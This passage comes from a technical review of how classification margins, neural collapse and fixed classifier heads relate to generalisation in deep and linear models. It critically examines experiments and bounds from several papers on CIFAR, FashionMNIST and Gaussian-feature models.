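| Dataset and network | Reordering | Rotation |
|---|---|---|
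| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 0.71 (0.21) | 1.07 (0.32) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34 | 0.71 (0.20) | 1.73 (0.54) |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet121 | 0.49 (0.16) | 0.63 (0.18) |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 1.38 (0.35) | 1.52 (0.46) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet34 | 1.37 (0.47) | 1.16 (0.40) |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet121 | 0.84 (0.23) | 1.59 (0.52) |

The paper also lists individual test losses for VGG11 on CIFAR-10, which run from 0.557 to 0.697. They are labeled "permutation" (reordering), but their range of 0.14 matches the summary figure for rotation rather than 0.034, the figure for reordering, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

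Gao and colleagues conclude that rotation and reordering affect performance on new data but not on the training data. They say this disproves an earlier claim by Yang and colleagues that fixing the head to a simplex still gives satisfactory results. That goes too far, since the networks within each group of ten differed by less than two points.

### Is the spread larger than chance?

Networks with exactly the same true risk would still get different scores on a finite test set. Suppose each network misclassifies 12.5% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which is about right for VGG11 here, and any two networks share half their mistakes. Then exactly one of the two is right on 12.5% of the images, and the standard deviation of their accuracies is √(0.125/20,000), or 0.25 points. With 35% mistakes, a plausible rate for CIFAR-100, it is 0.42 points. Most of the standard deviations in the table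 are close to these values or below them. Only ResNet34 with rotated vectors on CIFAR-10 clearly stands out. (If the networks share more of their mistakes, chance explains less.)

Using one seed does not remove run-to-run variation either, because a different head produces different gradients from the first step, and small differences tend to grow during training.

For rotation, one can say exactly what kind of variation this is. In these networks, an added linear layer with weight matrix A turns the output h of the earlier layers into the feature vector z = Ah. If R is the rotation, the score of class c is

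⟨R M_c, A h⟩ = ⟨M_c, RᵀA h⟩

The right side is the score that the *unrotated* head would give if the added layer had weights RᵀA. Gradient descent preserves this equality at every step, even with momentum and weight decay, because the gradients rotate along with the weights. So if nothing nonlinear comes between the added layer and the head, rotating the head has the same effect as starting the added layer from different weights, which have the same norm as the original ones and look just as random.

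Gao and colleagues acknowledge that margin and correlation do not explain the effect of rotation, and suggest looking for an explanation in the implicit bias of each layer. The equality suggests a simpler explanation, that the rotation runs measure ordinary sensitivity to initial weights.

The spread in accuracy across rotations also gives a rough estimate of run-to-run variation, which can be compared with the spread across reorderings. In five of the six settings, reordering produced a smaller spread than rotation, so the experiment gives no sign that the order of the class vectors matters beyond run-to-run variation. A proper control would be to train several networks with different seeds for each order. If the order matters, the average accuracies of the ten orders should differ by more than the variation among seeds would produce.

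### The covering-number bound

Gao and colleagues do offer a theorem to explain the effect of reordering. It assumes that moving an input by a distance a moves its feature vector by at most L·a, for some constant L. Take a new image of class i whose nearest training image of the same class is a distance a away. The training image beats class j by at least γ_ij, and the score difference can fall by at most L·a·‖M_i − M_j‖ on the way to the new image. The prediction is therefore correct if, for every rival j, a is less than

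r_ij = γ_ij / (L‖M_i − M_j‖) = (1/L) · √((ρ² − ⟨M_i, M_j⟩)/2)

The second form holds under full collapse, and is the geometric margin divided by L.

The theorem then needs the probability that a training image lies this close. The covering number N(r, i) is the smallest number of balls of radius r that together contain every image class i can produce. If a few balls are enough and there are many training images, a new image probably shares a ball with one of them. With N training images in equally large classes, the result is

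accuracy > 1 − (1/(2N)) · Σ_i max over j ≠ i of N(r_ij, i)

Classes with more varied images need more balls, so it could matter which class gets a close neighbour.

Gao and colleagues illustrate this with cats, dogs, cars and fire trucks, whose class vectors form a square in the plane. At first, cats are next to dogs and cars are next to fire trucks. Swapping dogs and fire trucks puts cats opposite dogs. They argue that this disrupts the relations between the classes and can harm training.

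However, the bound is the same before and after the swap. It depends only on each class's nearest neighbour, and on a square every class has neighbours at right angles, whatever the order. With ρ = 1, the smallest radius is 0.71/L for all four classes in both cases. The CIFAR-10 experiment has the same problem. In an ideal arrangement of ten vectors in six dimensions, every vector's nearest neighbour is at right angles to it. Reordering can change the bound only if some class vectors are further from their nearest neighbour than others.

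All pairwise margins in a simplex are equal, so reordering it changes none of them. Any reordering is also a rotation or a reflection, so by the argument above it amounts to a change of initial weights. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* with 32 and 256 feature dimensions, enough for a simplex, and test accuracy still varied under both operations.

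Their explanation is that real networks do not reach an exact simplex. They measured the pairwise margins of three networks on CIFAR-10 and found large differences between pairs, even after the training error had reached zero. Reordering could then change the bound. But if so, the ten networks may not have had equal margins, so their test accuracies do not show what happens when margins are equal. Neither paper checks whether the networks with wider margins were more accurate, which would test the explanation.

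The bound is also too loose to predict accuracy. It requires at least as many training images per class as balls, and the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of directions in which the images vary. With 20 directions, halving the radius multiplies the number of balls by about a million. The follow-up acknowledges this problem and adds a theorem that avoids covering numbers, but the new bound is vacuous. For 32 dimensions, 5,000 images per class and features of length one, a term that doesn't involve the margin is already about 35, and an error rate can't exceed 1.

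### Which class gets which vector

Jiang and colleagues, who introduced softmax codes, tested nearly the same example. They trained ResNet18 with two feature dimensions on the automobile, cat, dog and truck images from CIFAR-10. The best class vectors again form a square, and the classes can be assigned to its corners in three ways, not counting rotations and reflections.

When the network learned its own head, cats and dogs ended up as neighbours in all five trials. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because two of the three assignments make cats and dogs neighbours, so random choices would give the same result about 13% of the time.

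Fixing the head gave a clearer result. Test accuracy was 89.95% with cats opposite dogs, and 91.90% and 92.13% with the other two assignments. The test set has 4,000 images, so a gap of two points is about 80 images. If two networks share half their mistakes, the random choice of test images would typically produce a difference of about half a point. However, the paper gives only one accuracy for each assignment and no spread across seeds.

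All three assignments use the same set of target margins, so if the classes are the same size, the multi-class bound that sums a term for each pair is the same for all three. The least accurate assignment even has the widest margins for the two pairs that are hardest to tell apart, cats from dogs and automobiles from trucks.

Geometry may explain this. Features of length one lie on a circle. If cats and dogs are at opposite corners, a path along the circle from one to the other must pass through the region of one of the vehicles, so an image that looks halfway between a cat and a dog may be classified as a truck. When cats and dogs are neighbours, the same image falls on the boundary between them. In the covering-number argument, placing similar images far apart forces the network to have a larger L, which can cancel the benefit of a wider margin.

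A practical remedy is to determine the assignment from the data. Jiang and colleagues replaced the trained head with a running average of each class's features, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 was comparable to that of ordinary training.

### Does collapse carry over to test images?

Equal margins on the training set give little information about how the features of new images scatter. As with incomplete collapse, the margin on a new image depends on the class vectors and on e, the deviation of the image's feature vector from its class vector. Networks with the same class vectors can still differ in e, and all their mistakes come from e.

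Hui and colleagues ask whether, for a training set of any fixed size, e also vanishes on new images if training continues long enough. They distinguish weak from strong test collapse. In the weak form, every new image moves to one of the class points, though possibly the wrong one. In the strong form, it moves to the point of its most probable class. The strong form is unrealistic because a network trained on ten examples would then classify new images as well as possible. The weak form is possible in principle, as the construction at the start of this section shows.

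They measured the variation within classes relative to the variation between class means. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, this ratio collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. Larger training sets led to more collapse on test images and less on training images, so collapse on the training set can be a misleading guide to collapse on the test set.

A theorem in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) is consistent with this. It bounds the gap between the within-class variance on the training set and in the whole population by a term of order 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples in the class. The bound shrinks with more examples, but not necessarily with longer training on the same examples.

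Some standard training runs produce little collapse that could carry over to held-out data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) tracked the variation within classes for an image network on photographs of birds and celebrities, and for a language model on online comments and pairs of sentences. After an early drop, this variation stayed roughly constant, even when training ran for more than three times the usual number of steps. Its values on training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other.

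### Good test accuracy without collapse

Hui and colleagues point out that a network can generalize well without any collapse on its training set. Networks that see each example at most once do not fit their training data perfectly, but they can match the test accuracy of networks that fit theirs perfectly.

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) studied this question partly through grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones. In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, they trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division. The features began to collapse while the network was still only memorising, so some collapse can occur without good test accuracy.

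Their evidence for the converse comes from ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, not from the grokking runs. They added a loss term that rewards variation within classes and closeness between class means. In three runs with this term, the features moved away from collapse for most of training, and the angles between class means moved away from those of a simplex. Validation accuracy stayed at about 78%, the same as without the term.

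That accuracy is low for CIFAR-10. It rose to 94% with randomly cropped and flipped images and a version of the network better suited to small pictures, but the same term no longer prevented collapse. Making the term ten times stronger destabilised training. The experiment shows that a mediocre classifier does not need collapse, but not whether a good one does. It also does not report margins, so whether they stayed the same is unknown. Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026) used the same term in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, but they compared their own geometric measure with and without it, not test accuracy.

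Han and colleagues argue that relative flatness matters more than collapse. A network is flat in this sense if its training loss curves little when the weights of the head change, after allowing for the size of those weights. When they rewarded sharpness, validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 ended at around 60%. However, they acknowledge that their reward conflicts with cross-entropy because it also favours uncertain predictions. This conflict alone could lower accuracy.

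Relative flatness is also not independent of the margin. Han and colleagues prove that full collapse leads to flatness as the class vectors grow. For C classes and a raw margin of m, their limit on the curvature measure is roughly

C(C − 1)² · m² · e^(−m)

Doubling the margin from 10 to 20 makes this limit about 5,500 times smaller. So this kind of flatness, like the raw margin, can improve just because the class vectors get longer, with no change in test error.

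## How well do margins predict test error across many networks?

Researchers test how well margins predict test error by training hundreds or thousands of networks with different settings and comparing each network's margins with its performance on new data. When the networks belong to one family and are trained in a similar way, a regression on margins from several layers predicts the generalisation gap closely. Simpler margin measures do much worse when researchers change one training setting at a time, and for some, the relationship with the gap reverses when only the optimiser or the learning rate changes.

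Margins may correlate with test error across a collection of networks because something else, such as corrupted labels, both shrinks the margins and raises the error. In that case, widening the margins by other means might not lower the error. Even a strong correlation may not hold for networks trained with a recipe that the collection did not include.

### Turning margins into a predictor

A network has one margin per training image at every layer, so predicting test error from margins requires choosing which layers to use and how to normalise and summarise the margins. In their 2018 study of margin distributions, Jiang and colleagues measure margins at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers, using the approximate distance to the boundary described earlier.

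To normalise, they compute the variance of each coordinate of the layer's output over the training set, add up these variances, take the square root and divide every distance by the result.

They then describe each layer's margins by five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and the lowest and highest margins that remain after they set outliers aside. Four layers give 20 numbers, q_1 to q_20, and the prediction is

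predicted gap = b + a_1 ln q_1 + a_2 ln q_2 + … + a_20 ln q_20

where least squares on a pool of trained networks determines b and the 20 coefficients. Because of the logarithms, halving one of the numbers always shifts the prediction by the same amount. Logarithms need positive margins, so Jiang and colleagues leave out the training images that a network misclassifies.

Most other studies use a single number, often based on the tenth percentile of the output margins. This percentile, unlike the smallest margin, barely changes when a few images are mislabelled. The number can be the inverse of the percentile, which should be large when the gap is large, or a norm of the weights divided by the percentile, which imitates the form of the margin bounds.

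A regression's usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(predicted gap − actual gap)² / Σ(actual gap − average gap)²

R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average gap for every network. It can be negative on networks not used to fit the coefficients. An R² of 0.90 means the typical error is about a third of the spread of the gaps, since √0.1 ≈ 0.32.

### Hundreds of networks from one family

Jiang and colleagues trained 216 plain nine-layer networks and 216 ResNets with 32 layers on CIFAR-10, and another 324 ResNets on CIFAR-100. They varied the width, weight decay, type of normalisation layer and use of cropped and flipped images. They also varied dropout for the plain networks and the learning rate for the ResNets. Within each group, they fitted the coefficients on 90% of the networks and predicted the gaps of the other 10%, repeating this for ten different splits. The table gives the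 average R² on the held-out networks.

| Predictor | Plain, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalised, with logarithms | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| The same without normalising | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| The same without logarithms | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Best single layer | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Output margins divided by spectral complexity | 0.70 | not tested | not tested |
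| Input margin, from the scores' sensitivity to the input | below 0 | below 0 | below 0 |

Using several layers made a large difference only for the ResNets on CIFAR-10. Normalising helped less than one might expect, perhaps because networks within a group have similar scales. The spectral margins of Bartlett and colleagues were at a disadvantage because they exist only at the output, which gives five numbers instead of 20. But the best single hidden layer, which also gives five, scored 0.84, compared with 0.70 for the spectral margins.

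The regression's 20 coefficients can each be positive or negative, so it can predict a smaller gap from a narrow spread of margins at one layer and from small margins at another. In the three networks that Jiang and colleagues compared first, margins in the hidden layers moved away from zero as test accuracy rose, while margins at the input moved slightly towards it. A high R² therefore shows that the margin distributions contain information about the gap, but not that larger margins go with lower error.

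Also, Jiang and colleagues predicted the gap between training and test accuracy rather than the test error. They got a wide range of gaps by including networks with weight penalties so strong that they fitted the training images badly. Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 ran from 12% to 73%, and the gap from 1 to 75 percentage points. A network with a small gap can still be a poor choice, since one that classifies 13% of the training images and 12% of the test images correctly has a gap of only one point but a test error of 88%.

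The splits also made prediction easier than it looks, because Jiang and colleagues trained every plain configuration twice and every ResNet configuration three times. If they divided the networks at random, about nine in ten of the held-out plain networks had the same settings as a network used for fitting. They trained all the networks by gradient descent with momentum, so the scores don't measure how well margins predict test error under other optimisers.

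The last row shows the failure of only one estimate of the input margin. *Neural Expansion* reports a much stronger input-space correlation of 0.99 between test accuracy and the directional distances to the boundary described earlier. But that correlation is across ten epochs of training a single small network on MNIST. Both quantities rise as a network learns, so nearly any measure of training progress would correlate with test accuracy in the same way.

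### Changing one setting at a time

A correlation across a collection of networks can come from a single influential hyperparameter. Suppose someone trains four networks, one for each combination of two depths and two learning rates, and hopes that a larger inverse margin indicates a larger generalization gap.

| Network | Depth | Learning rate | Inverse margin | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
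| A | Shallow | Low | 1 | 5 |
| B | Shallow | High | 2 | 4 |
| C | Deep | Low | 11 | 15 |
| D | Deep | High | 12 | 14 |

Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs that a measure puts in the right order minus the share that it puts in the wrong order. The inverse margin correctly orders all four pairs of a shallow and a deep network, so it scores (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 even though it misorders both pairs that differ only in learning rate.

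The remedy is to compute the rank correlation within groups of networks that differ in only one setting, then average over the groups. In the example, the rank correlation is 1 in the two groups where only depth varies and −1 in the two groups where only learning rate varies, so the average is 0.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of this kind. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying the common training settings, and evaluated more than 40 measures from theory and earlier experiments. They hoped controlled comparisons would reveal potentially causal relations, and reported "surprising failures" among the measures. According to Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, many norm-based measures were less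 reliable than measures of sharpness, which is how much perturbing the weights raises the training loss.

An average over groups can still hide failures. Dziugaite and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, and Nakai and colleagues build on their approach. They define an environment as two configurations that differ in exactly one setting, and train each configuration several times with different random seeds. The sign error in an environment is the share of pairs that the measure orders wrongly. Pairs whose gaps are too close to distinguish on a finite test set get little or no weight. Ordering pairs at random gives a sign error of 0.5. In the example above, the sign error is 0 when depth changes and 1 when the learning rate changes. The average is 0.5, the same as for random ordering, but the worst case of 1 shows that the measure is misleading when the learning rate changes. Dziugaite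 and colleagues argued that a good measure should succeed in every environment, which is much harder than succeeding on average.

A 2020 NeurIPS competition asked entrants to write measures that would work on networks they had not seen. The margins divided by k-variance, described earlier, did well on the competition's networks.

### What an optimiser can do to a margin measure

A measure that predicts test error should stay about the same when test error does. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, checked this for many measures, including the path norm divided by the margin. To compute the path norm, one squares every weight in the network, feeds in an input of all ones, adds up the class scores, divides by the number of training examples and takes the square root. For a ReLU network without constant terms, adding up the scores gives the same result as multiplying the squared weights along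 each path from input to output and summing over all paths. The path norm avoids a defect of many simpler norms, which change when one layer's weights are multiplied by a constant and the next layer's are divided by it.

Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on 100 to 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They changed only the optimiser or the learning rate.

| Optimiser and learning rate | Approximate size of the path norm | Trend as the training set grows |
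|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | 100,000 at the start | Steady fall |
| Adam, 0.01 | 0.1 | Changes direction |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 at the start | Fall by a factor of 10,000 |

Dividing by the margin did not remove these differences. With momentum, for example, the divided curve was about ten times lower but had much the same shape. The network's test error barely changed with the optimiser or learning rate.

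The trend during training also depends on the optimiser. At a learning rate of 0.01, the network trained with momentum classified every training image correctly after about 27 epochs. Its path norm was near 500 and then slowly declined, as did the ratio of path norm to margin. The network trained with Adam took about 114 epochs to fit the training images, and its path norm rose from 0.01 to 1. The ratio rose too, and kept rising after the training error reached zero. The two networks' test errors stayed similar, although a prediction based on the ratio would be that further training helps the first network and harms the second.

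A likely reason is that larger scores keep lowering the cross-entropy loss after a network has fitted its data, and that with Adam more of the increase in scores comes from larger weights. Zhang and Louis also point to linear regression, where the norm of the solution can level off or keep changing as the training set grows, depending on which solution the training method tends to find. The same may happen in deep networks, since optimisers differ in which kind of margin they widen.

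Different optimisers find different classifiers, and Zhang and Louis agree that a good measure should respond when the difference matters. They object to measures that change a great deal when the test error does not.

To measure this, they trained three architectures on two datasets with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. They then compared pairs of networks whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. The table converts their scores into the factor by which a measure typically differs within such a pair.

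| Measure | Median over six settings | Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Path norm over margin | 2.6 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| Product of spectral norms over margin | 2 × 10^28 | 36 | 3 × 10^33 |

The product of spectral norms is unstable because it multiplies differences across layers. If the norms of 50 layers each differ by a factor of 4.7, their product differs by about 10^33. Network in Network has a smaller figure because it has far fewer layers. The product varies just as much without the margin, so almost all the instability comes from the norms. This is a problem for the theory because the margin bounds need a norm to correct for scale, which makes them unstable even though raw margins are fairly stable in this test.

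Zhang and Louis also construct a case where the weights grow but the classifier does not change. In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by a constant can leave every output the same. For such networks, they prove that a suitable schedule of growing learning rates produces the same function at every step as ordinary training, but with much larger weights. In their experiment on MNIST, the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude, whether or not it was divided by the margin, while test error stayed almost constant.

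A stable measure may still be a poor predictor of test error. The number of parameters, for example, is the same for every network of one architecture, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. A PAC-Bayes measure that was less sensitive to training settings than the path norm gave nearly identical values for MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the networks' test errors on these datasets clearly differed.

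### Corrupted and perturbed images

Nakai and colleagues ask which measures still predict the gap between training and test accuracy when the test images differ from the training images. They trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes, dropout rates and strengths of weight decay. They tested the networks on clean images, corrupted images and sequences of slightly perturbed images. The scores below are rank correlations between each measure and the accuracy gap, computed with one setting varied at a time and averaged over the three architectures.

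| Measure | Clean | Corrupted | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse of the tenth-percentile margin | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Euclidean norm of the weights over margin | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Sum of absolute weights over margin | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Sharpness, scaled by distance from the initial weights | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

If there are no ties, a score of 0.05 means that the inverse margin puts 52.5% of pairs in the right order, and a score of 0.23 means about 62%. The improvement on altered images makes some sense, because a wide margin leaves room for a network's outputs to change before its prediction does. But most of the improvement comes from one architecture, Network in Network, where the score rises from 0.09 on clean images to 0.44 on corrupted ones, the highest of any measure for that architecture. The other two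 architectures average only about 0.07 on corrupted images.

The gap on altered images includes the ordinary gap on clean ones. When Nakai and colleagues looked only at the drop from clean to altered test images, the inverse margin's score fell to 0.10 for corruptions and 0.16 for perturbations.

The low average on clean images hides two opposite relations, as the scores for individual settings show.

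| Setting varied | Inverse margin, clean | Inverse margin, corrupted | Norm over margin, clean | Norm over margin, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Weight decay | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0.29 | −0.16 |

Weight decay probably explains the negative score. It shortens the weights, which lowers the raw margins and raises their inverse, but it also tends to reduce the gap on clean images. The inverse margin therefore tends to rise as the gap falls. Dividing the norm by the margin corrects the sign for weight decay but loses nearly all the information about the learning rate. On corrupted images, shorter weights went with larger gaps when only weight decay varied, so the signs of both measures reverse.

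The near-zero scores for norm over margin are only weak evidence against the normalised margins in the theorems, because this ratio still depends partly on the scale of the weights. Nakai and colleagues divide a single norm of the whole weight vector by the margin. In the ten-layer example given earlier, doubling all the weights multiplies the margin by 1,024 but this norm by only two, so the ratio becomes 512 times smaller.

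Margins at several layers may be more useful under such shifts. *Maximiser la marge pour une détection robuste des photomontages* (Simon de Kergunic, Abecidan and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that detects faked composite photographs. Three copies that differed only in their random seed were all 84% accurate on ordinary test images, but their average accuracies were 66%, 72% and 74% after the images were sharpened, denoised and compressed in 20 different ways. The researchers then trained the network 200 times with different settings and kept the 138 versions that were at least 75% accurate on ordinary images.

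Networks with wider margins on the training images generally lost less accuracy on the processed images. The relation was clear for the first and last layers but absent in the middle ones. However, networks that were more accurate on ordinary images also tended to lose more, and the comparison does not control for this. Some networks with wide margins may therefore have lost little because they were less accurate to begin with. Simon de Kergunic and colleagues advise training several versions and keeping the one with the widest margins, but they do not report that version's accuracy.

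### From correlation to cause and to new recipes

Varying one setting at a time removes some misleading correlations, but it doesn't vary the margin alone. A higher learning rate, for example, changes the margins, the length of the weights and the sharpness of the solution together, and a correlation cannot separate their effects. Weight decay lowers both the raw margins and the gap on clean images, but this doesn't show that smaller margins reduce the gap.

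Testing whether wider margins cause lower test error would require widening them without changing anything else about training, which is difficult. Lyu and Li came fairly close by training one network for longer, which widened its normalised margin but did not improve its test accuracy. Wei and Ma lowered test error by training for wide all-layer margins, but their method changes the whole course of training, so the wider margins may not account for all of the improvement.

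One could test whether a predictor works under a new training recipe by fitting it on networks trained with some optimisers and applying it to networks trained with another. Jiang and colleagues did not do this in 2018. The path norms that Zhang and Louis measured suggest that the predictions could be very inaccurate, because a formula fitted to networks with path norms around 100,000 would have to predict the test error of equally accurate networks with path norms around 0.1.

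Nakai and colleagues tried the more practical task of choosing, from a set of trained networks, the one with the smallest gap on altered images, without seeing those images. They scored each choice from 0 for the best network in the set to 1 for the worst, and considered only networks with a very low training loss. Random choice scored 0.39 on average over 26 sets. The best measure, a form of sharpness, scored 0.13, and accuracy on held-out clean images scored 0.18, though the uncertainty ranges of these two scores overlapped. A margin-based predictor should therefore be compared with accuracy on a validation set, which most people who train networks already have.

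## Why can margins grow while test error rises?

Margins and test error are hard to separate in deep networks, but we can calculate both for a linear classifier on Gaussian features. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2021) studies such a model, in which test error depends on an angle that the training margin does not measure.

### Test error as an angle

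Suppose that the entries of the feature vector z are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the label is the sign of one entry, the true feature. Let s be the weight that a learned vector w gives to the true feature, and let c be the length of the rest of w. Muthukumar and colleagues call s the survival of the signal and c the contamination. The score of a new example is

⟨w, z⟩ = s · U + c · V

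where U is the true feature and V is another standard Gaussian, independent of U, that combines all the other features. The prediction is wrong if c · V has the opposite sign to s · U and is larger in size.

The pair (U, V) is a point in the plane, and every direction from the origin is equally likely. The true boundary is the line U = 0 and the learned boundary is the line s · U + c · V = 0. If these lines cross at an angle θ, the misclassified points fill the two wedges between them, which take up 2θ of the full 2π. Therefore

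test error = θ/π = 1/2 − (1/π) arctan(s/c)

The angle θ is also the angle between w and the true direction. An angle of 90 degrees gives a test error of 50%, 18 degrees gives 10%, and 1.8 degrees gives 1%. If the features have different variances, the formula still holds once you multiply each weight by its feature's standard deviation.

Test error therefore depends only on the correlation between w and the true direction, after both are scaled to length one. The training margin is also a correlation, but between w and the training examples. Training builds w from those examples, so w can correlate strongly with them even if it is nearly perpendicular to the true direction.

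### Two experiments with 32 examples

Muthukumar and colleagues trained hard-margin SVMs on 32 examples and kept adding features. In one experiment, the features were isotropic (independent, with equal variance). Only one feature determined the label, so every added feature was noise.

The other experiment used weak features. Each example has a hidden number X, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, and the label is the sign of X. Every feature equals X plus independent noise with standard deviation 1. A single feature barely predicts the label, but averaging d of them reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1/√d. The sign of the average gives the wrong label for 16% of examples with 320 features and for 6% with 3,200.

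The margin, measured with w scaled to length one, grew in both experiments as features were added. Test error rose in the experiment with isotropic features and fell in the one with weak features.

An approximation shows how this happens. When there are many more isotropic features than examples, the feature vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and have length about √d. The widest-margin classifier is then close to the one given earlier for perpendicular examples:

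w = (y_1 z_1 + … + y_n z_n)/√(nd)

When there are many more features (d) than examples (n), the maximum-margin classifier has a margin of about √(d/n) on every example, so all the examples are support vectors. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that every example is a support vector with probability at least 1 − 2/n once d exceeds 10n ln n + n − 1, which is about 1,140 for 32 examples.

To find the test error, consider the sum y_1 z_1 + … + y_n z_n. Each example adds the absolute value of its true feature, which averages √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so the signal in the sum is about 0.80n. Each of the other features adds up to a random total of about √n, and together these totals have length √(nd). Their ratio is

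s/c ≈ √(2n/(πd))

The table gives results for n = 32. The values for weak features come from a similar calculation that accounts for the hidden number the features share. All the values are approximations, not measurements.

| Features | Margin | Margin divided by feature length | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 isotropic | 3.2 | 0.18 | 42% |
| 3,200 isotropic | 10 | 0.18 | 47% |
| 320 weak | 3.4 | 0.19 | 31% |
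| 3,200 weak | 10.9 | 0.19 | 14% |

With 3,200 features, the two margins differ by less than a tenth, but one test error is more than three times the other.

The training margin is also a poor guide to the margins on new examples. With 3,200 isotropic features, every training example has a margin of about 10, while the margins on new examples average 0.06 and typically vary by about 1 in either direction. Fitting wrong labels made early stopping useful in an earlier example, but it is not the cause here because the labels in this model contain no noise.

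### Why this does not contradict the margin bound

The isotropic margin grows only because the feature vectors get longer. Divided by their length, it stays at 1/√32, or about 0.18, which is the margin 32 perpendicular unit vectors would have with any labels. The main term of the fixed-feature bound is 2R/(γ√n), and with R = √d and γ = √(d/n) this is 2 for every d. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is true but gives no information. The leave-one-out bound is also uninformative, because it allows R²/γ² = 32 mistakes on 32 examples.

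For weak features the main term is about 1.85, so the bound is vacuous there too. Muthukumar and colleagues computed a bound by Bartlett and Mendelson for both experiments and found it above 1 throughout. The margin bound therefore does not explain why test error falls with weak features, even though the margin rises as the error falls.

### Exact results for large numbers of features

*The generalization error of max-margin linear classifiers* (Montanari, Ruan and colleagues, 2019) replaces such approximations with exact limits. It derives the limits of the widest margin and of the test error of the classifier that achieves it, as the number of features d and the number of examples n grow together at a fixed ratio. The features are Gaussian and may be correlated, and the labels may be partly random. The formulas already match simulations with a few hundred features and examples.

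With isotropic features, no linear classifier separates the training data until d/n passes a threshold, which is 1/2 if the labels are coin flips. Just above the threshold, the widest margin is close to zero and the test error is at its lowest. As d/n increases, both rise, and the error approaches 50%. The margin grows faster than the feature length, so the margin bound falls while the true error rises. The bound never drops below 1, even without its constant factor.

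In a second model, the label depends equally on 800 features. The classifier is trained on 400 examples and uses only the first d features, so it misses some relevant ones when d is below 800. Once the data are separable, test error falls as d increases to 800, because each added feature is relevant, and then rises, because the rest are noise. The margin rises throughout, so it doesn't show which d gives the lowest error.

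The third model resembles a neural network with one hidden layer, where the hidden weights are random and fixed and only the linear head is trained. As the hidden layer gets wider, test error falls steadily and the margin rises. This fits the usual view that larger margins go with lower test error, but the bound is again above 1 at every width. The proof covers Gaussian features with the same correlations as the hidden units. Montanari and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for the hidden units themselves, and their simulations are consistent with this.

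When the hidden layer is very wide, the classifier fits every training label, but it has the same test error as a soft-margin linear classifier that is trained on the original inputs and tolerates some training errors. The random nonlinear part of each hidden unit acts like independent noise, and with many such units the classifier can use this noise to fit awkward examples without much effect on its other predictions.

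*Large scale analysis of generalization error in learning* (Huang and Yang, 2020) derives similar formulas for soft-margin SVMs, penalised logistic regression and a related method called distance-weighted discrimination. Huang and Yang use the replica method from statistical physics, which is not rigorous, and check the results against simulations.

### When widest-margin classifiers do well

Isotropic features are an unfavourable case because nothing distinguishes the true feature from the noise before training. Muthukumar and colleagues also study data in which a few features, including the true one, have higher variance than the rest. The widest-margin classifier then keeps more of the signal and spreads the contamination thinly over many unimportant features.

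In one experiment they used 529 examples and 12,167 features, 23 of which were favoured. Their theorem describes what happens as these numbers grow together at set rates. For this experiment, the theorem's two thresholds are where the favoured features have roughly 5 and 24 times the variance of the others. Classification error approaches 50% below the lower threshold and zero above it, but predicting the *size* of the true feature still fails until the variance passes the higher threshold.

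Classification is easier than predicting the size because only the ratio s/c matters. The squared error in predicting the size is (1 − s)² + c², which is small only when s is close to 1. If s = 0.1 and c = 0.01, this error is 0.81, not much better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero, but the classification error is only about 3%. Flipping a share ν of the training labels multiplies the signal by 1 − 2ν, which does not change the limits as long as ν is below one half.

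Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, study two classes whose feature vectors scatter around opposite centres, μ and −μ. If the scatter has variance 1 in every direction and d is at least of order n², the test error of the widest-margin classifier is at most

exp(−C · n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d))

for some constant C, provided that the centres are not too close together and not too far apart for the given d. For a fixed number of examples, ‖μ‖ therefore has to grow faster than d^(1/4) for the error to vanish as d increases.

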